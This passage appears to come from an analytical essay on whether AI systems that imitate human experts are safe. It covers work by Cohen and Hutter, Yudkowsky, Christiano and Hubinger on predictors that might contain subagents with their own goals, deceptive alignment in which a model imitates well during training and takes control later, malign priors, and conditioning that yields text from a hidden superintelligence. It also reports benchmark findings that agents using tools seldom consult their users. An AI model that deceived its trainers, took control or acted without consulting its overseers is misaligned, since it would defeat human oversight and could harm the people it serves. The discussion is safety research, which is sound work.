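Assistants based on language models already ask questions without any such rule. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analysed millions of interactions, including many with its coding agent, Claude Code. According to Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code*, it paused to ask for clarification more often than people interrupted it. Counting pauses doesn't show whether Claude Code asked at the right times.

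*DelegationBench* (Pochampally, 2026) tested more directly when models ask the user, using ten language models and 156 scenarios. In one scenario, a user asks the model to clean up generated files, and the model has to decide whether it may permanently delete one. Every model asked the user less often when it carried out tasks with tools than when it judged a proposed action. For one model, the rate fell from 47.5 percent to 4.2 percent. Putting the question in a different but equivalent way changed how often a single model chose to act by up to 52.5 percentage points.

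Three of the models almost perfectly followed written rules about when to ask, so the difficulty is mostly in cases that the rules don't settle. People find those cases hard too, and the three who labelled the scenarios all agreed on only 79 of them. Still, a model that asks far less often once it has tools shouldn't decide whether to consult the scientist. A laboratory would do better to leave that decision to a separate program that compares the models' probabilities, as the cautious imitator does.

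If the imitator's rule were applied to text one word at a time, it would ask too many questions to be usable. Even if the retained models agreed so well that only 2 percent of the probability was left over for asking at each word, the imitator would ask about ten questions per 500-word page and finish only about one page in 24,000 without asking. Many of those questions would be about wording, such as whether the scientist would write "heat" or "warm". A usable version would have to compare what the models propose for a whole step of the plan, and someone would have to decide which differences between two proposals matter.

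## Whether a powerful predictor could pursue goals of its own

The cautious imitator's guarantees concern the probabilities that its models of the scientist produce, not how the models compute them. In a large neural network, training finds parameters that predict the notebooks well, but the developers may not know what computation those parameters perform. Critics of imitation worry that this computation could include a process with its own aims, which predicts people accurately only as long as doing so serves those aims.

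### Predicting a person can be harder than being one

In *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*, Eliezer Yudkowsky (2023) points out that predicting a text can take more ability than writing it. He imagines a web page where each line gives the product of two prime numbers and then the primes, such as "8,633, 89, 97". Whoever made the list only had to pick two primes and multiply them, but a predictor is given the product first and has to factor it.

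Suppose the predictor knows that the smaller prime comes next and has two digits, but can't factor. If it treats all 21 two-digit primes as equally likely, its penalty is log 21, or about 3 nats. A predictor that can factor has no penalty. With primes hundreds of digits long, a computer can still write the list easily, but ordinary computers can't do the factoring in practice.

The same thing happens when a model predicts a laboratory notebook. A scientist heats an alloy, sees it crack at 640 degrees and writes the temperature down. The model has to guess the temperature before reading it, so training rewards it for understanding alloys better than she does. Yudkowsky's examples include the results sections of scientific papers and news stories about events that nobody could have foreseen.

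He also argues that an actress who knows someone well enough can play them convincingly, including their mistakes, without being prone to those mistakes herself. Since predicting people is a different and harder task than being a person, he would be surprised if language models ended up thinking as people do.

Commenters on the post mostly accepted that training on text keeps rewarding ability beyond the human level, but some objected to drawing conclusions about the trained model from this. One argued that the post supports a claim about the training task, but its title makes a claim about the finished model. Another noted that predicting the internet almost perfectly is beyond any human, but predicting it fairly well takes much less than human ability. A network could likewise do well on the notebooks without ever guessing a cracking temperature, because most of the words are far easier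 to predict.

The harder task therefore doesn't determine what the network learns. Producing human text in an inhuman way isn't dangerous in itself, since the case for imitation rests on what the imitator writes. But in unfamiliar situations, the network could behave in ways a human wouldn't. It may also have learned things that no scientist knows, and it could use them if some part of it had a goal they would serve.

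Cohen and Hutter examine five arguments that a powerful predictor would contain a computation that pursues its own goals, which they call a *subagent*. (Their sixth argument, about an imitator continuing a story in which an AI takes over, concerns the situation the imitator is modeling.) They restate each argument in their own steps, and in several cases their version is a stronger claim than the original.

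### A process that decides what to compute

Yudkowsky (2008), in *Dreams of Friendliness*, was answering people who wanted a superintelligence that only answers questions. They supposed that it wouldn't need any goals. He replied that it would need them to decide how to think, because it has to choose problem-solving strategies, gather information and pick one answer out of a huge number. Cohen and Hutter turn this into an argument about imitators:

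1. Predicting a person very well sometimes requires decisions about what to think about.
2. Those decisions have to serve a goal, which is an accurate prediction.
3. Most goals are easiest to reach by first gaining complete control over humanity and its resources.
4. The subagent that makes the decisions will recognise this and take control.

Yudkowsky makes the claim about goals in his post, though he applies it to question-answering machines and doesn't argue step by step that one would take over. He wrote that a powerful optimiser without human values is very scary even if it only wants to answer questions, and added that he wasn't saying such a machine would be impossible to build.

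Cohen and Hutter first object that a single prediction is a very short-term goal, so conquering the world is a poor way to achieve it. Their main objection concerns what the subagent would believe about its own actions. Suppose it decides whether to put effort into the furnace readings or the scientist's mood. It could take the simple view, that its choice changes a calculation that produces a prediction and nothing after that matters, or the worldly view, that its choice changes the state of a computer on Earth and, through it, perhaps everything else.

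Both views fit everything the subagent has experienced, because its choices have never visibly affected anything outside the calculation before the calculation ended. Cohen and Hutter expect it to adopt the simple view, since agents that learn successfully tend to prefer simple explanations. It would then see no way to take over anything.

Cohen and Hutter argue that the worldly view requires more than the knowledge of Earth that the subagent already needs to predict the scientists. Earth contains the computer, but a description of Earth includes only the choices that actually happen. To decide between options, the subagent also has to consider the ones it will reject. It therefore needs a rule for inserting each imagined choice into its picture of Earth, at the right spot in the right machine, and physics doesn't provide one. On the simple view, inserting the choice is easy because it is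 just one variable in a small calculation.

They also consider whether a calculation could affect the world early by making the hardware misbehave. That would have to happen a first time, and engineers work hard to stop normal activity from having such effects. A subagent that has never seen such an effect has no reason to look for one.

The reply is convincing for an imitator that learns from a fixed record. Ordinary training scores predictions of text already written, so it can reward a calculation on page twelve for helping the network predict page thirteen, but not for changing page thirteen. Developers could lose this protection if they rewarded accuracy over a whole project in which the imitator's pages affect what the scientists do next. The simple view would then no longer fit the subagent's experience, and the subagent could score better by making the scientists more predictable.

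An earlier step in the argument also has a gap, because a network can direct its effort through habits learned in training, without comparing consequences. Similarly, an experienced chemist looks straight at the right column of a table without planning to.

### A planner inside the imitator

In January 2023 Yudkowsky wrote on Twitter that anyone who can simulate a human doing means-end reasoning must have the ability to do it somewhere inside them. Means-end reasoning is working out which actions will achieve a goal. Cohen and Hutter's version of the argument adds that the planning part of the network will discover that controlling humans is the best way to achieve its ends, and so will take control. In the sentence they quote, Yudkowsky makes only the claim about ability, which they don't dispute.

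They argue that a planning routine does nothing until something gives it a goal, a list of available actions and a description of what those actions do. Suppose the scientist is about to order a furnace. To predict what she will do, the network might give a planning routine her goal, with emails as the available actions. The routine returns the emails she would probably send, but it doesn't send them.

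The result would be different if the available actions were writing values into the computer's memory, because finishing the calculation would then carry out the plan. But the scientists in the notebooks never plan in those terms, so the network doesn't need to run the routine that way to imitate them.

A laboratory may well connect its imitator to an email account, though, and then the emails are sent. The distinction between working out a plan and carrying it out no longer protects anybody. The laboratory has to rely on Cohen and Hutter's other point, that a predictor needs the human kind of planning, which they describe as pretty good and a bit lazy. This planning also serves the scientist's goal, not a goal of the planning routine itself. That is enough to answer the argument for a faithful imitator. But the network can still plan, and later training that rewards results could put that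 ability to other uses.

### Planning without the human limits

In *Imitation learning considered unsafe?*, Krueger argued that a model that favours simple explanations should learn roughly how people plan, but not exactly. For example, a person might plan only a certain distance ahead, or have wants that can be fully satisfied, and the model might learn to plan without either limit. Krueger said only that this "might" produce a dangerous planner. He also listed reasons for doubt, including that the model's errors could be fairly harmless and that developers could choose models that don't plan.

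Cohen and Hutter go further. They argue that achieving something optimally is often a simpler idea than achieving it as a human would, so an imitator will probably explain some human actions as optimal ones. In similar situations it will then act optimally, which typically means taking control first. This is closer to Krueger's comment to Cohen on *Just Imitate Humans?* that he was worried about superhuman planning because it is presumably simpler than human planning.

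Cohen answered that the data would quickly rule it out. Suppose a predictor starts by giving "she plans like a superhuman" 2<sup>100</sup> times as much weight as "she plans like a scientist", because the description is 100 bits shorter. If each of the scientist's actual words has a probability of one half under the human explanation and one in a hundred under the superhuman one, each word shifts the odds toward the human explanation by a factor of 50, and 18 words are enough to cancel the initial advantage.

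Cohen and Hutter consider the possibility that people act optimally in a few kinds of situation. A model would then have to describe people as perfect planners in those situations and as ordinary humans everywhere else, which is an awkward explanation of the whole record. They also consider whether training might produce a wrong explanation because it differs only slightly from the right one. They reply that training selects explanations by how well they fit, so if a better one is that close, an advanced algorithm will probably find it.

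Krueger's original example is harder to dismiss. A planner who looks 500 years ahead and one who looks five years ahead will nearly always agree about tomorrow's furnace run. Suppose they differ on one page in 10,000, and each such page shifts the odds toward the five-year planner by a factor of 50. If the odds start at a million to one in favor of the 500-year planner, it takes four of those pages to overcome them, or about 40,000 pages in total. A dozen scientists who each write ten pages a day, 250 days a year, would write that many in about 16 months.

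Still, a person of ordinary ability who cares about the distant future isn't obviously dangerous. To cause a catastrophe, the model would also have to acquire superhuman skill, which would show in ordinary text.

Krueger called Cohen's answer "a very good argument" but doubted that neural networks learn like an ideal predictor weighing hypotheses. He pictured their training as a series of "aha" moments with a lot of memorising in between. A network might discover planning in general, and only later learn that people plan over short periods, use rules of thumb and observe restrictions. Until then, it would be a capable planner without those human limits.

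This stage may pass without harm while the developers are only training the network on finished notebooks, because nobody acts on what it writes. The stage becomes dangerous if they stop training too early or let the network act while it is still learning. It could also last indefinitely for situations that the data barely cover. For example, the notebooks may contain thousands of decisions about furnace temperatures but none about what to do with control of the power grid. So Cohen's answer works for everyday situations but leaves open what the network would do in unfamiliar ones.

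The Maia chess models provide a little evidence. "Win the game" is a much simpler description of a player's aim than a description of all her habits, yet the models learned those habits well enough to match people's moves more than half the time. Perfect chess also takes far more computation than the models have, so they could not really have predicted moves by working out perfect play. To test Krueger's suggestion, researchers could check whether copies of a chess model saved throughout its training play better than its demonstrators before the model learns to make their mistakes.

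### Data from a simulated civilisation

Christiano's argument, from a 2016 post, concerns an idealised predictor that assigns a weight to every program that could have produced the data so far, halving the weight for each extra bit of length. The starting weights are called the universal prior, and predicting with them is called Solomonoff induction.

Suppose this predictor receives the scientists' keystrokes. One kind of program that fits them simulates Earth and reads off the keyboard in the laboratory. Another kind simulates a different universe, with simple laws, in which intelligent beings evolve. They realise that someone elsewhere may be using their universe as a hypothesis to predict data, so they start producing data that this person might be trying to predict. For years the output matches the scientists' keystrokes. Then, at an important moment, the beings send something else, chosen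 to get the people who rely on the predictor to serve the beings' interests.

Mark Xu's *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* summarises the claim that many programs contain agents with preferences, and that those agents will try to influence the prior and succeed. *Some problems with making induction benign, and approaches to them* applies the problem to a case close to human imitation. People ask the predictor what a person in a sealed room will write after thinking for a year, and they intend to act on the answer.

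More data doesn't change the odds between the hostile explanation and the honest one, because both make the same predictions until the crucial moment. If the hostile explanation began with a billionth of the honest one's weight, an imitator that samples has about a one-in-a-billion chance of following it. If the hostile explanation began with more weight, the imitator will probably follow it.

The dispute is therefore about which explanation is shorter. Christiano noted that the honest explanation needs many bits to specify where in the universe the data come from. Specifying a universe with simple laws takes few bits, and he thought that beings trying to influence the prior might account for more than a billionth of it, or even a millionth.

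Cohen and Hutter call part of this a mistake, because the beings also have to pick this keyboard out of everything they could imitate. They would have to choose it from some range of important worlds where a false prediction would benefit them. An explanation could instead describe that range directly and place the source of the data in one of those worlds. Cohen and Hutter argue that leaving out the beings makes the explanation simpler.

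Christiano and Cohen had debated this in 2021. Christiano imagined a civilisation that spends a tiny share of its resources over an immense time studying where such predictors are used. Even if the probability that it decided to interfere were only 1 percent, the explanation would become just 7 bits longer. Cohen objected that the beings couldn't know how the program turns their universe into output, and would never find out whether they had guessed right. Christiano answered that they could send signals through many channels at once. He thought a deliberate signal would be easier to read out of a universe than the contents of an arbitrary camera on Earth.

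Cohen and Hutter also argue that if the hostile explanation were the simplest, people ought to believe it about their own lives. *Changing my mind about Christiano’s malign prior argument*, by a former sceptic of that argument, gives a reason why this need not follow. People know that they are part of the world they observe, but the idealised predictor doesn't assume that it runs on a computer inside that world. It treats the inside of a star as an equally likely source of its data. Beings who want to influence decisions would only target places where somebody makes decisions, so the hostile explanation needs less extra information to specify where the data comes from.

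The same post lists many conditions the beings' universe would have to meet. It would have to be simple, produce intelligent life fairly early, and have room for a vast number of simulations, and its inhabitants would have to care a lot about influencing other universes. The post ends with a guess that the universal prior probably isn't malign in practice.

Cohen and Hutter haven't settled the question for the idealised predictor. The argument is much weaker for a neural network, which does a limited amount of calculation for each word and can't simulate the history of a universe. But a commenter on the former sceptic's post pointed out that limits on running time would usually rule out a full simulation of our own universe too, so the honest explanation would also have to be an approximation.

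*“The Solomonoff Prior is Malign” is a special case of a simpler argument* restates the argument for a superintelligent machine that honestly tries to predict what will happen. This version doesn't require simulated universes inside the predictor. An imitator would presumably be vulnerable only if it reasoned about who might be producing its data and why, which training on laboratory notebooks does little to encourage.

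### Imitating well in order to act later

The last and best known of the five arguments is what Cohen and Hutter call the Deceptive Alignment Argument, which they adapt to imitation from a 2019 paper by Hubinger and co-authors. Suppose training could produce either of two networks. One works out how the scientist might behave and reports the probabilities. The other contains a subagent with its own goal, such as producing as much alloy as possible. The subagent knows that it is in training, that poor predictions will change its parameters, and that its output will affect the world after training. So it predicts the scientist accurately to keep its goal intact, and waits until it can take control.

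Both networks get the same score, so the developers can't use it to tell which one they have. According to Cohen and Hutter, the 2019 paper claimed only that deception *could* happen, and all its examples involved reinforcement learning. They say that Hubinger and many others believe the point applies to all machine learning, but that computer scientists don't usually accept claims about one algorithm based on examples from another.

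They then ask why the subagent would hold those beliefs. Training only requires it to help make one prediction. Nothing it has observed implies that the world continues after that prediction is made and the parameters are updated. It also doesn't need a view about what "it" is, and existing planning programs work without one.

This is less reassuring for a model that learns from the internet, which contains a great deal about how developers train and use neural networks. It is unclear why the model would apply this information to itself, but ordinary training might sometimes reward it for starting to do so. For example, if some of the text comes from earlier versions of the same model, recognising that text would improve its predictions.

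Cohen and Hutter also object that the subagent couldn't protect its parameters. Some part of the network, which they call the subimitator, has to predict what the scientist would do. During training, the subagent is useful only if it passes on the subimitator's answer every time, which takes no intelligence. Its parameters would be more useful for spotting exceptions and plausible alternatives, so training should gradually repurpose them until the subagent can only pass on the answer. The subagent can't prevent this, because doing anything else would make the predictions worse.

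The subagent and the subimitator might share parameters. Cohen and Hutter compare this with a network that learns to name the subject of a picture and the artist in a recording. If the developers stop training it on recordings, it gets worse at naming artists as the shared parameters become specialised for pictures. They expect an unused ability to scheme to decay in the same way. They admit that this argument isn't conclusive and depends on how the network is built.

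Their objection is strong against a subagent that takes up capacity the predictor could use, but weaker against a dormant one. If a group of parameters has no effect on any prediction in training, changing them slightly doesn't change the penalty, so the penalty doesn't cause training to remove them. Many training procedures, however, also shrink every parameter slightly at each step. With a reduction of one part in 100,000 per step, an unused parameter would fall below 1 percent of its original size after 500,000 steps. Parameters that the subimitator also needs would remain, because training would keep restoring them.

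The argument also needs an explanation of how the subagent arose, since it would have to improve the predictions before it could wait for anything. Krueger's "aha" moments could be that explanation. If a network learns to plan before it learns the human limits, for a while it contains a useful planner with goals that aren't quite human. A sufficiently capable planner at that stage might try to avoid the later corrections. Cohen and Hutter rebut the two arguments separately, but the arguments are more worrying in combination. Even so, the planner would have to understand its own training and survive while contributing nothing that the subimitator couldn't do without it.

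### Hubinger's case for a simple, safe imitator

Hubinger thinks safe imitators are possible but that developers can't count on getting one by accident. If they train a model until it behaves like someone they trust, and know nothing else about it, he thinks the model probably has some other objective that happens to produce similar behaviour. He also claims that some fairly simple kinds of agent imitate a safe person safely, and that developers should work out what these look like and design training to produce one.

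A system whose goal is accurate imitation might seize more computers to imitate better. To avoid this, Hubinger proposes giving it an objective about its own actions, such as whether the word it writes is the one the scientist would write, rather than about the state of the world. He cites a proof by Alex Turner that the general incentive to gain power disappears when an objective depends on the history of actions and observations.

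For this to work, the system must keep the same definition of its action whatever it learns. Suppose it learns that its words are voltages in a chip, and that those voltages slightly warm the room. It should still treat the words as its action and ignore the warming. Hubinger thinks that any powerful system would have a good enough model of the world to make this distinction. He acknowledges further problems, including how the system should reason about other agents.

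One critic asked Hubinger whether he was describing something like an old chess program, whose designers wrote down its objective, rather than a modern network, for which designers choose only the training penalty. Hubinger replied that he was separating the kind of model developers should want from the method of getting it. His argument is therefore about what kind of model could exist, and a method for training one is still missing.

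Hubinger's safe imitator is much like Cohen and Hutter's subagent that considers nothing outside its own calculation. Cohen and Hutter expect training to produce this narrow focus by default because it is simpler, whereas Hubinger expects that developers will have to aim for it.

### What experiments on trained models can test

Experiments could help with this disagreement, but only if they test models trained purely to predict. Cohen and colleagues describe the leading language models as reinforcement learners tied to a predictive base policy. If one of these models deceives its testers, it may have learned that deception earns a high score, or it may be imitating a deceitful person. Neither would show that pure prediction creates a subagent. Likewise, good behaviour from a pure predictor doesn't show that the model is still safe after reinforcement learning.

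A better test would use a copy of the model saved before reinforcement learning began. Lies from that copy would still be hard to interpret, because an accurate predictor of human text will lie where a person would have. A stronger sign of a subagent would be that a model that usually predicts people well suddenly predicts them badly, especially when its output has serious consequences. However, a capable subagent might depart from human behaviour only once, in a situation the testers never created.

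Cohen and Hutter's claim about parameters is easier to test. Researchers could take a small predictor and build in a routine that changes its behaviour when its input contains a signal that never appears in the training text. They could then continue training it purely on human writing and measure how long the routine lasts. This would show whether training removes an existing routine, but not whether training would create one. Repeating the test on networks of different sizes would show whether spare capacity helps the routine last.

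## Choosing the situation in which the expert is predicted

A predictor with no subagent inside it can still return text that no human would write. If asked for a scientist's paper from 2040, it predicts what will be published under her name that year, which an AI may have written. Wentworth described the extreme case, in which the model correctly predicts that an AI will take over the world before 2050. If asked for one of his posts from 2050, the model then returns what a vastly more capable AI would publish under his name, presumably to further its takeover.

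The same thing can happen with today's date if the laboratory asks for unusually good work. Suppose AI systems write 1 percent of the texts that fit a prompt. The laboratory then adds a condition that 1 in 10 AI texts and 1 in 10,000 human texts would meet, such as a reviewer's statement that the paper solved a famous problem. Out of a million texts, 1,000 of the 10,000 by AI systems would meet the condition, along with 99 of the 990,000 by people. A text that meets it is therefore about 91 percent likely to be an AI's, and an imitator that samples from perfectly accurate predictions would write as an AI about that often.

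Hubinger and colleagues use chess as an example. In 1990, an exceptionally strong game was almost certainly played by humans, but by 2022 a strong enough game had to come from a program. An AI predicted in place of a human may be harmless, but the argument for imitation is about what people would do, so it gives no reason to think so.

Their main fear is that the predictor will start predicting a malign superintelligence. The predictor could do damage this way without being superintelligent itself. They compare it to a human researcher who tries hard to write exactly what such an AI would write, and say nobody should follow that researcher's advice. This could happen even if the training data contain no examples of such an AI, because the predictor only has to give some probability to one existing.

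An imitator's own pages can also lead it to predict a machine author instead of the expert. Hubinger and colleagues had a version of GPT-3.5 write a short article on the future of AI, and the article ended by crediting "an AI writer". When they asked for the author's name at the top instead, the model gave the name Sophia. They caution that later training may have taught this model to describe itself as an AI. Still, once the laboratory's imitator has written pages twelve to forty, it might, if it predicts well enough, recognise them as machine-written and continue as a machine would. Hubinger and colleagues suspect that recognising machine-written text is easier than writing text that nobody could identify as machine-written.

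### How much published text AI writes

The 1 percent in the example was realistic for ICLR 2026, a large machine learning conference. Downes quotes an analysis in which Pangram, a company that makes software for detecting AI text, classified 199 of the submitted papers, or 1 percent, as fully AI-generated. In 9 percent of submissions, AI had written more than half of the text.

Estimates for the web are higher. *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?* (Bestvater, Smith and colleagues, 2026) found significant signs of AI authorship in 10 percent of a random sample of 10,000 English-language pages taken in July 2026. Among pages published since ChatGPT came out in November 2022, the share was over a third. This figure covers only pages with a publication date in their code, about 10 to 15 percent of each sample, and Pew Research Center warns that they aren't a random subset of the web.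 Graphite, a marketing firm, looked only at new articles and estimated that AI had mainly written 49.9 percent of them in the first quarter of 2026. That share has been around half since early 2025, according to Axios' *AI hasn't overtaken human writers online* (2026).

A laboratory can make it more likely that the predicted author is human by conditioning on a web address, such as a university's. Only about 1 percent of pages on .edu and .gov sites showed signs of AI authorship in 2026, a much lower share than on the web as a whole. The detector had already flagged around half a percent of pages on these sites in 2021, before ChatGPT existed.

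The share of research papers written by AI depends on what counts as AI writing. *Estimating the prevalence of LLM-assisted text in scholarly writing* (2025) suggests that about 10 percent of papers published in 2024 show signs of a language model's involvement. *More than half of recent astronomy papers are written with language-model assistance* (2026) puts the share in astronomy at 54 percent for 2025 and 87 percent for the first half of 2026. But the astronomy figures include every paper in which a model played some part. Authors who declare such help nearly always say they used it to improve the language, in which case the research plan is still their own.

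Results also depend heavily on the detector's settings. NeurIPS (2026), another machine learning conference, checked submissions to its track for "position papers", which argue for an opinion. The track's rules allowed AI only for light editing. The detector flagged every passage in 28.2 percent of the papers when it read about 300 words at a time, but in only 2.2 percent when it read about 100. When the organisers tested the shorter passages on ten papers written by ChatGPT, none had every passage flagged, so 2.2 percent is probably too low.

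A paper's named author may also not have done all the work. Contaldi (2026), in *Is the arXiv Apocalypse upon us?*, studied a surge in papers posted to the preprint server arXiv. Contaldi, the sole human author, reports that an AI model gathered the data, ran the analysis and wrote the first draft under his direction. A predictor asked for a 2026 paper by Contaldi would therefore be right to predict a good deal of AI writing.

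### Whether the best work comes from AI

The example also assumes that AI texts meet the standard a thousand times as often as human texts, and this assumption matters even more. The table gives the chance that a text meeting the standard was written by an AI, for several shares of AI text and assumptions about quality.

| Share of texts by AI | AI meets the standard 1,000 times as often | Equally often | One tenth as often |
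|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 91% | 1% | 0.1% |
| 10% | 99.1% | 10% | 1.1% |
| 35% | 99.8% | 35% | 5.1% |
| 50% | 99.9% | 50% | 9.1% |

Evidence from one field suggests that the right-hand column was closer to the truth in 2026. Arditi, Arcuschin and Lee (2026), in *An analysis of AI-generated content at the Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop*, ran the same detector on 801 submissions about the inner workings of neural networks. Over 90 percent of the papers chosen as highlights had fewer than a quarter of their passages flagged, and papers that read as heavily AI-generated were much less likely to be accepted. For now, asking for an excellent paper of this kind makes a human author more likely.

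This could change quickly, and mathematics may be changing first. Arditi and colleagues mention an OpenAI model that found a counterexample to a longstanding conjecture by Paul Erdős, and mathematicians then verified and praised the counterexample. Review scores can also mislead, because a laboratory that conditions on glowing reviews may unknowingly select for AI text. Among 24 heavily AI-generated papers that each had at least one review that read as AI-written and one that read as human, scores were 1.38 points higher on average in the reviews that read as AI-written.

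### Whether a date in the prompt works

All this assumes that a model given a future date really predicts the future. Hubinger and colleagues doubted in 2023 that models did this. GPT-3.5 tended to write as if it were in the present, even when they told it otherwise. An older version often classified newspaper articles dated after 2022 as fake, though it might accept the same article with a date of 2100. It also accepted an article about midterm elections when the article was dated to years without midterms. They took these results as weak evidence that the model treated text from the future as fiction.

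A model like this returns text from a *counterfactual present*, a version of today in which the prompt happens to be true. That avoids text written by the AIs of 2050, but it limits the laboratory to work that somebody could plausibly produce now. Hubinger and colleagues point out that a text titled "The Definitive Alignment Textbook" could be a serious book or an April Fools' joke, and today it is more likely to be a joke.

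They suggest training on texts in order of date, so that the model always predicts later text, or attaching the true date and web address to every training text. The laboratory could then ask for a page from a particular site with a future date. The labels would have to be accurate throughout training, or the model would learn that dates are sometimes wrong. A model trained this way might be far more useful, but it would also be more likely to predict text written by future AI systems.

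### How many bits imitation can buy

To help, the model has to predict well enough to come up with new research, but not so well that it foresees an AI takeover and writes as the AI would. Wentworth didn't know whether the range between the two is wide enough to be useful. He measured the size of a user's request in bits. Each bit halves the possibilities, so picking out an outcome with probability *p* takes log<sub>2</sub>(1/*p*) bits. If the model assigns humanity a 1-in-32 chance of surviving advanced AI, a user who wants research from a future with survivors is asking for 5 bits. If the chance is one in a million, the request is about 20 bits. Wentworth argued that imitation can supply only a limited number of bits, so it helps most when humanity is already close to succeeding.

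Hubinger and colleagues describe a possible source of such a limit. Suppose the predictor assigns a one-in-a-million probability to a malign superintelligence already existing in secret and faking whatever evidence the laboratory conditions on. A 5-bit condition raises the probability that this AI produced the text to only about 1 in 31,000. A 20-bit condition raises it to roughly one half, and a 30-bit condition to 99.9 percent. The laboratory can't lower the starting probability by adding more evidence, because the hidden AI could fake that too.

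Wentworth wanted a true counterfactual, where the user changes a fact inside the model, because conditioning only adds evidence. If the laboratory's prompt includes newspaper reports from 2045 that no AI has taken over, the model has to infer what sort of world would produce those reports. One possibility is a world where an AI has taken over and runs the newspapers. If the laboratory could set the fact directly inside the model, the model would not have to infer it from the reports.

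Even that might not be enough. If the model gives humanity a one-in-a-million chance of avoiding a takeover, the most likely ways of avoiding it are bizarre, such as an asteroid strike or aliens stepping in. Hardly any of those worlds contain researchers working in peace for thirty years, so the laboratory would have to specify the counterfactual in detail. Wentworth hoped that tools for understanding a model's internals could eventually make this possible.

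He still thought people should try the method in an emergency. If human-level language models arrived next month and nobody could delay them, he would have the user ask for alignment research from the near future, then check it for warnings before asking for research from further in the future.

### Two replies to Wentworth

One commenter argued that a condition can be very unlikely without making the model's task harder. Any particular record of rain and sunshine over thirty days has about a one in a billion chance if each day is a coin toss, but that month is no harder to predict than any other. The commenter imagined choosing weather that keeps certain voters at home, so that politicians who favour strict AI regulation win. The model would then predict a safer world without having to do anything extraordinary.

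This is a good answer to the claim that every bit takes the model further out of distribution. Whether it answers the worry about a hidden AI depends on what that AI would do. If the AI had no reason to prefer this weather, the record is equally unlikely with or without it, and the chance that it is behind the text stays at one in a million. If it had guessed which weather the laboratory would ask for and could fake the record, all 30 bits count as evidence that it is behind the text. The commenter accepted that the model might suspect an AI of arranging the weather, but said the question was whether the condition makes a hostile AI less likely faster than it makes the whole world unlikely.

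Another commenter proposed keeping the date fixed. The model predicts one day of a researcher's work, then predicts the same researcher waking up on the same morning, with no memory of that day but with written notes from it. Repeating this many times could produce years of work without requiring the model to predict a future year. Only a takeover in the present could contaminate the predictions, and the developers could occasionally check them against the real researcher.

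Hubinger and colleagues give a reason to doubt this. A year's worth of research is much less likely to appear overnight than to take a year, so notes that do appear overnight are evidence that an AI wrote them. The laboratory could try to make the situation less strange by regularly having real scientists start their day from a thick file of somebody else's notes, and training the predictor on what they do next. It is an open question whether that would stop a capable predictor from taking the notes' origin into account.

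### Steering predictions towards people

Hubinger and colleagues consider several other ways to get human text from a predictor, some of which change the world that the prompt describes. The laboratory could condition on an event that slows AI development, such as a disaster at the factories that make advanced chips, or a nuclear war that leaves enough safety researchers alive to continue working. The model must assign the event a fairly high probability, and its estimate may differ from the laboratory's. If it assigns a lower probability to nuclear war than to a hidden superintelligence faking the news of one, the condition makes the model more likely to predict text written by an AI.

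A user could instead accept that AIs will write some of the predicted text and try to make those AIs safe, for example by conditioning on every major developer using a careful method. But someone who knows which method to name could simply use it, unless the prompt can also describe more cooperation or testing than the real world offers. Hubinger and colleagues see this approach mainly as a backstop.

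Training only on old text sets the prediction in a time when powerful AI was less likely, but it gives up all the data since then. A model trained on later data could still be given a prompt with an old date, but an impressive result would be evidence that the date is wrong. Suppose one in a million texts labelled 2015 is a recent AI text with the wrong date. If 1 in 10 of these AI texts and 1 in 10 million of the human texts would meet the laboratory's standard, a text labelled 2015 that meets it is about as likely to be an AI's as a person's.

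Developers could also keep recent data and remove everything AI systems wrote, hoping the model learns that AIs exist but that it never has to predict one. This needs a nearly perfect filter, because even a little AI text in the data would teach the model that it sometimes does. Current detectors fall well short of that. In the conference organisers' small test, the detector never flagged text in which AI had written the last 20 percent or less. Hubinger and colleagues add that a malign AI could get around any filter by persuading people to write what it wants.

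Splitting a project into many short, separate predictions keeps each one close to the present. But if each has an independent one-in-a-thousand chance of predicting a deceptive AI, the chance that at least one in a thousand predictions does so is 63 percent. The risk grows much more slowly if the predictions are strongly correlated, for instance because the model's predictions already reflect whether deceptive AIs are common and only the laboratory is unsure. Users could also accept only proofs that a computer can check, but very little of what they want from an expert is a proof of this kind.

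Hubinger and colleagues also suggest limiting what is asked of the model, by requesting slightly better work each time and stopping when the results no longer improve. Asking for more than the model can deliver adds risk without any benefit. They hope that careful conditioning can safely produce work as good as the best that any group of humans could do. They expect a model asked for anything better to predict an AI's work, almost by definition. One good page of a paper is well within this limit, but a complete solution to alignment within a week probably isn't.

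### Predictions that change what they predict

Scientists read the imitator's predictions and act on them, so a prediction can help make itself true. Hubinger and colleagues give the example of a model that predicts the stock market will fall, after which its users sell and the market falls. Several forecasts might each come true if announced, and it isn't clear which one the model would give.

Suppose the laboratory's funders read a forecast of whether the alloy project will collapse. If the model forecasts a 5 percent chance, they keep paying, and if it forecasts 99 percent, they pull out. Either forecast turns out to be right. The average log-loss is about 0.20 nats for the first and 0.06 for the second, so a model that chose the more accurate forecast would wreck the project. Hubinger and colleagues therefore worry that such a model would push the world towards being predictable, and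 they note that humans are easier to predict when they are dead.

Training on finished text doesn't reward a model for considering its own influence, but it doesn't teach the model to ignore that influence either. Hubinger and colleagues would like a predictor that never takes its own effects into account, but they find this hard to define, let alone train. These effects include readers' reactions and the reactions of other AI systems that try to guess what the predictor will say.

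One remedy that Hubinger and colleagues propose uses a random number. People commit in advance to ignoring the prediction if a certain number comes up, and the prompt says that it did. The model is then predicting a world where nobody reads its answer. But it might infer that an AI had tampered with the number, and people in that world might still read other predictors' answers. Asking only about the past has a similar weakness, because a model that takes its own existence into account might give more weight to histories that lead to its creation. Hubinger and colleagues conclude that the predicted world probably has to contain no powerful AI, which is even harder to arrange than a world without malign ones.

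Another comment on Wentworth's post was more optimistic. The commenter argued that if reading the model's research doubles the chance of success, then success is the only prediction consistent with its own effects. But a prediction of certain failure is also consistent, because doubling a zero chance of success leaves it at zero.

A more ordinary version of the problem will arise in the laboratory. The imitator predicts page twelve of the scientist's plan, and she sees nothing wrong with it and pastes it in. The page now counts as her writing, though she would have accepted several others just as readily. If the developers later train on the finished plan as an example of her work, the imitator is partly learning from its own output, and it could drift away from her habits while its measured accuracy improves. If she wrote some pages without seeing a prediction, the developers could check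 the imitator against those.

### Continuing the story of a dangerous AI

A predictor might also go wrong because of what people have written about AI. Cohen and Hutter find this argument in a 2022 short story by Gwern Branwen, who they say considers the scenario plausible enough to discuss but not likely. In their version, an imitator starts to treat its recent output as the opening of a story about a superintelligent AI. It continues the way such stories usually go, so it takes control and humanity dies.

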